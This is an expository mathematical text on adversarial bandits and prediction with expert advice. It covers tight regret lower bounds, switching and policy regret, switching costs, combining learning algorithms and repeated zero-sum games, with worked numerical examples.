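Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) removed the restriction in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. They proved that for N ≥ 2K and T ≥ K ln(N/K), an adaptive adversary can force any learner to have a pseudo-regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$.

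Suppose there are eleven actions and 1,001 experts. Ten of the actions form five pairs, and 1,000 of the experts form five batches of 200, one for each pair. Each expert in a batch tosses a fair coin to choose which of the pair's two actions to recommend. In an ordinary batch, another fair coin toss determines which of the two actions loses 1, and the other loses 0. The adversary may make one batch special by hiding a slightly better expert in it. That expert's recommended action loses 1 with probability 1/2 − ε instead of 1/2.

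The remaining action loses with probability 1/2 − ε/2, and the remaining expert always recommends it. That expert is best when no batch is special, so a learner has to recognise this case too. In general there are $k=(K-1)/2$ batches of $n=(N-1)/k$ experts.

**Low regret requires finding the special batch.** Whenever the learner plays outside the special batch, it loses at least ε/2 more on average than the best expert. (If no batch is special, the spare action takes the special batch's place.) A learner with a pseudo-regret of at most εT/1000 therefore plays outside the special batch in at most T/500 rounds on average. By Markov's inequality, it plays in the special batch in at least three quarters of the rounds with probability above 0.99. An observer could then identify the special batch as the one the learner plays most.

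**Testing one batch takes about $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.** Exactly one action of a pair loses, so playing either action reveals the loss of both, and with it the result of all n experts in the batch. The learner therefore has full information within a batch, but it still needs enough rounds to distinguish the better expert from a lucky one. After M rounds, the luckiest of n ordinary experts has about $M/2+\sqrt{M\ln n/2}$ correct answers, while the better expert has about $M/2+\varepsilon M$. The better expert stands out only when M is larger than about $\ln n/(2\varepsilon^2)$.

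The proof makes this precise by comparing the learner's observations in an ordinary batch with those in a batch whose better expert the adversary has picked at random. For a particular expert $v$, the likelihood ratio between the game in which $v$ is better and the ordinary game is a product of M factors, 1 + 2ε for each correct answer by $v$ and 1 − 2ε for each wrong one. If $v$ really is the better expert, the mean of the product is $(1+4\varepsilon^2)^M$, and if another expert is, the mean is 1. Averaging over the n candidates and using Jensen's inequality bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of observations by

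$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{(1+4\varepsilon^2)^M-1}{n}\Big).$$

This stays small until $(1+4\varepsilon^2)^M$ is comparable to n. Chase and colleagues deduce that a test that is right 95% of the time needs at least $\ln(n/10)/(8\varepsilon^2)$ rounds on average to identify an ordinary batch as ordinary.

**With k batches, the time is multiplied by k.** Suppose a learner could find the special batch, or conclude that there is none, in fewer than $k\ln(n/10)/(20\varepsilon^2)$ rounds on average when all batches are ordinary. It would then play some batch fewer than $\ln(n/10)/(20\varepsilon^2)$ times on average. To test a single real batch, one could put it in that position, simulate the others with coin tosses, and use a real round only when the learner plays the real batch. This would give a correct test in less time than any correct test can take.

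The adversary sets $\varepsilon=\sqrt{k\ln(n/10)/(100T)}$, so that the search takes at least 5T rounds and no learner can complete it in T. The pseudo-regret is therefore at least of order εT. Since k is about K/2 and n is about 2N/K, εT is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$. In the example with 100,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0012.

The theorem settles how the regret grows, but its constant is 1/100,000, so in the example it guarantees a regret of only about 0.012, which is too small to be useful. Coin-flip losses give a much larger lower bound. Suppose that in each round a fair coin decides which of two actions loses, and each of 1,000 experts recommends one of the two at random. Any learner then has an expected regret of about 510 after 100,000 rounds. For ten actions and 1,000 experts, the minimax regret therefore lies between about 510 and Exp4's bound of 3,720.

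Chase and colleagues published the result at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. Seldin's textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), already gives the new rate as tight.

### Small pools and short games

The condition N ≥ 2K leaves no gap between the upper and lower bounds when N is between K and 2K. In that range, $\ln(N/K)$ is below 0.7, so Kale's upper bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which matches the ordinary bandit's lower bound.

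With fewer experts than actions, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$. At most N different actions appear in the advice in any round, so N replaces K in the second-moment step, and the logarithm becomes a constant. No learner can improve on this order, because if each of the N experts always recommends a different action, the problem is a bandit with N actions. A learner with ten experts and 10,000 advertisements therefore has the same minimax regret, up to a constant, as a learner with ten advertisements and no experts.

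The condition on T keeps ε at 0.1 or below. For ten actions and 1,000 experts, it requires only 46 rounds. In shorter games the minimax regret is of order T, so the learner cannot guarantee anything useful.

### Why the adversary reacts to the learner

The adversary in the proof adapts to the learner only by choosing when to refresh the advice. A batch gets fresh advice for the round after the learner plays it, and otherwise repeats its old advice. An unrestricted learner sees all the advice before it acts. If every batch had fresh advice in every round, the learner could wait to play a batch until its advice was especially informative, for example until it split the most promising experts evenly. The number of times the learner played the batch would then no longer measure how much advice it had seen, and the simulation that multiplies the time by k would fail. Because unplayed batches repeat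 their advice, the learner gains nothing by waiting. Ito's restricted learner commits to an expert before it sees the advice, so his adversary can be oblivious.

This leaves a gap for unrestricted learners against an oblivious adversary, where Kale's upper bound holds but the best proven lower bound is still Seldin and Lugosi's. Their conjecture is therefore false for adaptive adversaries but formally open for oblivious ones. Chase and colleagues conjecture that Ito's oblivious adversary already forces the full rate on every learner. Neither a proof nor a refutation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

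Adaptivity does change the rate for a related measure in ordinary bandits, the best regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Against an oblivious adversary, this bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) proves that an adaptive adversary raises it to at least order $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$. For 1,000 actions and δ = 0.01, the second rate is about 1.6 times the first.

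Given this result, the claim in the abstract of Chase and colleagues' paper that the minimax *expected* regret is now known also needs care. Their lower bound is for the pseudo-regret and so holds for the expected regret too. But when the adversary is adaptive, Kale's upper bound, like Exp3's, limits only the pseudo-regret. The two bounds match for the pseudo-regret against adaptive adversaries, but they do not show that the expected regret has the same order.

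## What regret against a fixed comparator leaves out

Suppose action 1 loses 0 in each of the first 50,000 rounds and 1 in each of the next 50,000, while action 2 does the reverse. Each action loses 50,000 in total. The exponentially weighted forecaster with a fixed learning rate also loses at least 50,000 on average, because it never does better than the best single action, and its regret is at most 186. A player who switched from action 1 to action 2 after round 50,000 would have lost nothing.

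### When the best action changes

The forecaster misses the change because, at the tuned rate, action 2's weight has fallen to $e^{-372}$ of action 1's by the halfway point, and only an equally long run of losses by action 1 can make the weights equal again.

Auer and colleagues dealt with this in Exp3.S, which is the reward version of Exp3 with one addition. After each round, every action also receives a small fixed share of the total weight:

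$$w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{(\gamma/K)\,\tilde x_t(i)}+\frac{e\alpha}{K}W_t.$$

Here $\tilde x_t(i)$ is the importance-weighted reward estimate, γ is the probability of a uniform draw, and α is a small number such as 1/T. No action's share of the weight can now fall much below α/K, so any action can regain weight quickly.

The proof cuts the game at the rounds where the comparator changes action and applies Exp3's argument to each stretch separately. At the start of a stretch, the comparator's new action may hold only about α/K of the weight. This has the same effect as a small starting weight, so each stretch contributes $\ln(K/\alpha)$ divided by the learning rate γ/K. Against any sequence made of $S$ constant stretches, the expected regret is at most

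$$\frac{K\big(S\ln(K/\alpha)+e\alpha T\big)}{\gamma}+(e-1)\gamma T.$$

With α = 1/T and γ tuned to $S$, this becomes

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{KT\,(S\ln(KT)+e)}.$$

For ten actions, 100,000 rounds and ten stretches, the regret bound for Exp3.S is about 31,100. Exp4 could also handle this comparator, with one expert for every sequence of at most ten stretches. Its bound would be about 15,000, but it would need roughly $e^{113}$ weights, while Exp3.S needs ten.

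The tuning requires $S$. A learner that doesn't know it can set $\gamma=\sqrt{K\ln(KT)/T}$, and the theorem then gives, for every $S$ at once,

$$(S+e-1)\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}+e\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\ln(KT)}}.$$

(Auer and colleagues' corollary omits the $e-1$, but their theorem doesn't justify the omission.) The regret bound now grows with $S$ instead of $\sqrt S$. In the example, it is about 44,300 for ten stretches and exceeds $T$ from 25 stretches on. The tuned bound stays below $T$ up to about 105 stretches.

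Whether a learner can avoid this penalty depends on the adversary, and against an adaptive one it cannot. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that if a learner keeps its regret against sequences with one change below $C\sqrt{KT}$, then for larger numbers of changes $S$ an adaptive adversary can force regret of order $\frac SC\sqrt{KT}$. The untuned Exp3.S is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best possible compromise against such an adversary.

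Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, give a two-action version of the argument that shows how the adversary takes advantage of the learner's need to explore. Action 1 always loses 1/2. Action 2 normally loses 1, but occasionally, in a period when the learner rarely tries it, its loss drops to 0. As soon as the learner draws action 2 and discovers this, the adversary raises the loss back to 1. The learner has to keep trying action 2 to avoid missing the good periods, and each try outside them loses 1/2 more than action 1, but it can't exploit a good period after finding it.

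An oblivious adversary cannot change the losses in response to what the learner discovers. A learner that finds action 2 has loss 0 can therefore keep playing it and gain 1/2 per round over action 1, which offsets the regret from exploring. Qian and Wei used this to match both optimal rates when the learner knows the number of changes and the losses are constant between changes. Zhang then settled the general case in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (September 2026). The paper gives one algorithm with expected regret of order $\sqrt{SKT}\,(\ln T)^4$ for every $S$ at once, on every loss table fixed in advance.

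Zhang's learner starts by running Exp3.S at a low rate. In each round, it flips a fair coin to decide whether to update Exp3.S or test it. In test rounds, small auxiliary learners, each assigned to one interval of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds, move a little probability towards single actions. The main learner estimates how much these shifts have reduced the loss. When the reduction is large enough to offset the extra regret of a higher rate, it restarts Exp3.S with the rate doubled. It therefore never has to estimate $S$ or locate the changes.

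The result is about growth rates. The factor $(\ln T)^4$ is about 17,600 at T = 100,000, and even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound for ten actions and a fixed comparator would not drop below T until after more than five trillion rounds.

### When the losses depend on the learner's past

Ordinary regret also does not measure how the learner's choices affect its later losses. Suppose all losses in round 1 are 0. If the learner plays action 1 in that round, every action has loss 1 in every later round. If it plays any other action, all later losses are 0. A learner that starts with action 1 therefore has a total loss of T − 1 over T rounds, when starting with any other action would have given a total loss of 0. Its ordinary regret is still 0, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

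Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use this example to argue that ordinary regret loses its meaning against an adaptive adversary. Write the loss of round $t$ as a function $f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with $f_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i)$, the loss of playing $i$ in round $t$ after the learner's own history. Nobody could have obtained that total, since it requires the adversary to react to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. Policy regret uses the loss that the comparator would really have suffered:

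$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(i,\dots,i).$$

The two definitions agree when the adversary is oblivious.

Without further assumptions, no learner can keep policy regret small. The learner plays some action first with probability at least 1/K. The adversary knows the program, so it can identify that action and set all losses to 0 unless the learner starts with it, in which case every later loss is 1. The policy regret is then at least (T − 1)/K, and the learner chooses its first action before it receives any feedback. Exp3 also has large policy regret against a less artificial adversary, which copies Exp3's computations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 is about to draw it. Exp3 then drifts towards uniform draws and loses about 1/K per round, although any single action, played throughout, would have a total loss that grows more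 slowly than T.

What helps is a limit on the adversary's memory. Suppose $f_t$ depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues then play in blocks. The learner draws one action, repeats it for τ rounds, with τ larger than $m$, and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm the block's average loss as if it were a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary remembers nothing but the repeated action, so the losses are those that this action would have had if the learner had played it from the start. The first $m$ rounds can be off by at most 1 each. With Exp3 as the bandit algorithm, the policy regret is at most

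$$\sqrt{2\tau TK\ln K}+\frac{mT}\tau+\tau,$$

and a τ of order $T^{1/3}$ makes this of order $T^{2/3}$. For ten actions, 100,000 rounds and $m=1$, the best block length is about 21 and the bound is about 14,600. Exp3's ordinary bound is 2,146. Arora and colleagues apply the same method to Exp3.S, and get order $T^{2/3}$ against sequences with a fixed number of changes.

A learner can also have low ordinary regret and high policy regret, or the reverse. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does. Let $g$ be the smallest such advantage. A learner's ordinary regret against constant defection is at least $g$ times the number of rounds in which it cooperates, so a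 learner with low regret must defect nearly always. Against tit-for-tat, which repeats the learner's previous move, this learner earns about 0.2 per round, while constant cooperation would have earned 0.6, so its policy regret over $T$ rounds is about $0.4T$. A learner that always cooperates against tit-for-tat has at most constant policy regret but ordinary regret of at least $gT$. This game therefore shows that low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret, a question raised in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

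Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round, so the block method works on it. In every round except perhaps the first, a block of 21 cooperations earns 0.6 and a block of 21 defections earns 0.2. The learner therefore finds that cooperation has the higher block average.

### Switching costs

The simplest adversary with a memory of one round adds a loss of 1 whenever the learner changes action. Brokerage fees and the cost of reconfiguring a production line have this effect. The learner again plays in blocks, so it switches at most once per block, and the bound in the example is still about 14,600, now on the sum of its regret and its switching costs.

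Under full information, the penalty for switching experts hardly matters. The exponentially weighted forecaster can keep its current expert with probability $w_{t+1}(n)/w_t(n)$ and otherwise draw afresh from the new shares, and each expert is still chosen with probability equal to its share. The chance of a fresh draw after round $t$ is at most $\eta\hat\ell_t$, so the expected number of switches is at most ηT. Adding this to the regret bound and retuning η gives a bound of $\sqrt{4.5\,T\ln N}$, or about 1,020 for ten experts and 100,000 rounds. Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler published this idea in 2010 as the Shrinking Dartboard algorithm.

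Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the bandit learner cannot do likewise, and that its total must be of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In their construction, one hidden action is better than the others by ε in every round, and all actions share a random baseline that moves from round to round. A learner that stays with one action sees only the baseline move, so it can learn about the hidden action only by switching and comparing the losses just before and after. Up to logarithms, finding the hidden action takes about $K/\varepsilon^2$ switches, and failing to find it adds about εT to the regret. The two are equal when ε is about $(K/T)^{1/3}$, which makes both of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

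If the baseline were fresh noise in every round, the learner could average it away without switching. An ordinary random walk prevents this, but it drifts far outside the interval from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues use a walk in which the baseline of round $t$ takes one random step from that of an earlier round, found by changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0. For example, round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Every round is then at most about $\log_2T$ steps from the start, so the walk stays bounded. One switch also separates at most about $\log_2T$ rounds from the rounds they build on, which limits what the learner can find out from it.

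Since a switching cost is a special case of memory, the $T^{2/3}$ rate of the block method is also the best possible against adversaries with bounded memory, up to logarithms. The result also implies that, even when switching carries no charge, an adversary can force any bandit algorithm that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$ to switch $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) has since determined, up to logarithms, the minimax regret for every game in which each action reveals a fixed set of losses.

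A logarithmic gap remained in the bandit case until November 2026, and most people in the field probably expected the lower bound to be the loose one. Instead Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, improved both sides and found that the minimax cost is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\big(\ln(2+T/K)\big)^{2/3}}$$

whenever this is below T. Playing one action per block is therefore not optimal. Gan's learner picks two candidate actions for each block and changes from one to the other at a random moment. It then compares their average losses over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the change, which gives the most weight to the rounds nearest to it, where a shared baseline has moved least. Occasional short detours to a third action, more likely after a high loss, cancel an error term that comes from holding on to the same action. The proved constant is 310, so for ten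 actions the bound is below T only after about two million rounds, and for any realistic horizon the simple blocks have a far better guarantee.

All these upper bounds assume an oblivious adversary. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) recalls why. Suppose there are two actions, and the one the learner has just played loses 1 in the next round while the other loses 0. From round 2 on, the learner either stays and loses 1 or switches and incurs a switching cost of 1. Its losses and switching costs therefore total at least T − 1, while the better action's losses total at most (T − 1)/2, so regret is linear in T. In the same game, a learner whose total is T − 1 has zero policy regret, because playing either action throughout would also lose 1 in every round after the first.

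### Opponents who respond by a fixed rule

The $T^{2/3}$ rate allows for losses that change arbitrarily from round to round. A learner can do better against an opponent whose response rule is fixed. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers games played in episodes of several moves, in which neither player sees the full state. The opponent's behaviour in each episode is a fixed, smooth function of the learner's last $m$ policies. The learner can then achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithms, and no learner can do better. It keeps each policy for a long stretch, and these stretches may double in length, but it drops a policy early if the data contradict the model behind it. Because the policy changes rarely, the opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to $m\ln T$ to the regret.

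Liu and colleagues instead strengthen the comparator. They compare the learner with the best strategy that can respond to the history, as tit-for-tat does, taking into account how opponents would have responded to that strategy. They prove that this kind of regret cannot be kept low unless the comparator changes slowly over time and both it and the opponents have imperfect memory. Limiting memory to one round is not enough, because a player can encode earlier events in its latest moves. If the influence of past moves decays exponentially and the comparator changes slowly, their algorithms achieve sublinear regret, although one needs a subroutine for non-convex optimisation that may be impractical.

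### Strategies that learn from the learner's data

In a pool of experts, the same difficulty arises even with an oblivious adversary, because the experts may be learning too. Suppose strategy A always recommends an action that loses 1/2. Strategy B has a list of 10,000 other actions and tries the next one each time the learner follows B, until it finds one that loses nothing and stays with it. Only the last action on the list loses nothing, and each of the others loses 1. A learner that always followed B would lose 9,999 over 100,000 rounds.

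An Exp3 learner that chooses between A and B in each round loses 1 every time it follows B and 1/2 every time it follows A. Its regret bound of 527 means that it follows B at most about 1,050 times on average before the search ends, so by Markov's inequality the search ends in at most about 11% of runs. In all other runs the learner loses at least 50,000. Its ordinary regret is still small, because the comparator is the advice B actually gave, and that advice lost 1 in every round. Exp4's guarantee has the same limitation.

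Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo took up this problem in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006). Their learner follows one expert for a whole phase and judges each expert only by the phases in which it followed that expert. The phases get longer over time, so that the learner can see how well an expert performs when followed for long enough. As Arora and colleagues point out, the analysis assumes that a learner can discover the true value of any fixed action, at any point in the game, by repeating it for long enough. This rules out irreversible mistakes such as the fatal first choice. De Farias and Megiddo also analyse long-run average performance in their own framework, which makes their results hard to compare with regret bounds.

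*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016), by Agarwal and colleagues, gives regret bounds for a pool of M learning algorithms. In each round the master algorithm, Corral, draws one of them and plays the action it proposes. Corral then gives every algorithm an importance-weighted loss, so each one learns as if it were playing every round, but its loss estimates get noisier the less often Corral picks it.

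If Corral's probability of drawing an algorithm never falls below 1/ρ, the mean square of that algorithm's losses grows by up to a factor of ρ. In the proofs for Exp3 and Exp4, this multiplies the second-moment term by ρ and the tuned regret by $\sqrt\rho$. Agarwal and colleagues call an algorithm stable if its regret $R$ grows to at most $\rho^aR$ for some exponent $a$, which is 1/2 for Exp3 and Exp4. Some limit on this growth is necessary. The searching strategy B has exponent 1, because it needs ρ times as many rounds when the learner follows it with probability 1/ρ.

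Corral must still offset the term $\sqrt\rho R$, which could be huge. Each time the inverse probability of drawing an algorithm passes a threshold, Corral raises that algorithm's learning rate by the factor $e^{1/\ln T}$ and resets the threshold to twice the inverse probability. A small share of uniform draws keeps every probability above $1/(MT)$, so this happens fewer than $\log_2 T$ times for each algorithm, and the rate grows by a factor of at most about 4.2. In the analysis, the increases add a negative term of order $\rho/(\eta\ln T)$ to the regret bound against that algorithm. The sum of this term and $\sqrt\rho R$ is at most of order $\eta R^2\ln T$, however large $\rho$ is.

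Marinov and Zimmert analyse a related master algorithm. If each of the M algorithms it combines has regret $\sqrt{cT}$ on its own, the combination has regret at most $2\sqrt{cMT}+\sqrt{2MT}$. If their regrets differ, no single tuning is right for all of them. Marinov and Zimmert prove that any master that does as well as possible against an Exp4 run on a small pool must do worse than necessary against an Exp4 run on a large one.

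### Zero-sum games, where ordinary regret is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks row $i$ of a payoff matrix, the opponent picks column $j$, and the learner receives a reward $M(i,j)$ between 0 and 1. By von Neumann's theorem, the game has a value $v$, and the learner can secure an average reward of at least $v$, whatever the opponent does, by choosing each row $i$ with some probability $p^*(i)$. A player who knows the matrix can compute $p^*$. Auer and colleagues consider a learner who knows only the number of rows $K$ and sees only its own payoffs. If this learner plays Exp3.1 for $T$ rounds, its expected payoff per round is at least $v-R/T$, where $R$ is Exp3.1's pseudo-regret bound with $T$ in place of the best action's total reward.

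The proof takes three steps. Let $j_t$ be the opponent's column in round $t$.

1. The learner's expected total payoff is at least $\max_i\mathbb{E}\sum_tM(i,j_t)-R$, by the definition of pseudo-regret.
2. The maximum over rows is at least the average over rows with the probabilities $p^*$, which is $\mathbb{E}\sum_t\sum_ip^*(i)M(i,j_t)$.
3. The inner sum is at least $v$ in every round, by the choice of $p^*$, so the total is at least $vT-R$.

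For ten rows and 100,000 rounds, Exp3.1 comes within 0.16 of the value per round, and the loss version of Exp3, tuned to the horizon, comes within 0.021. These figures don't depend on the number of columns, and they hold even if the opponent knows the matrix and the learner's program and reacts to every move. The first choice can't be fatal here because the matrix is the same in every round, and $p^*$ secures $v$ whatever column the opponent chooses.

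The proof doesn't use the opponent's payoffs, so in any repeated game the same guarantee holds for the amount a player can secure regardless of what the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 0.2, which is what the low-regret learner got from tit-for-tat. A zero-sum opponent who plays well holds the learner to an average of at most $v$, but tit-for-tat would have given the learner 0.6 if the learner had kept cooperating.
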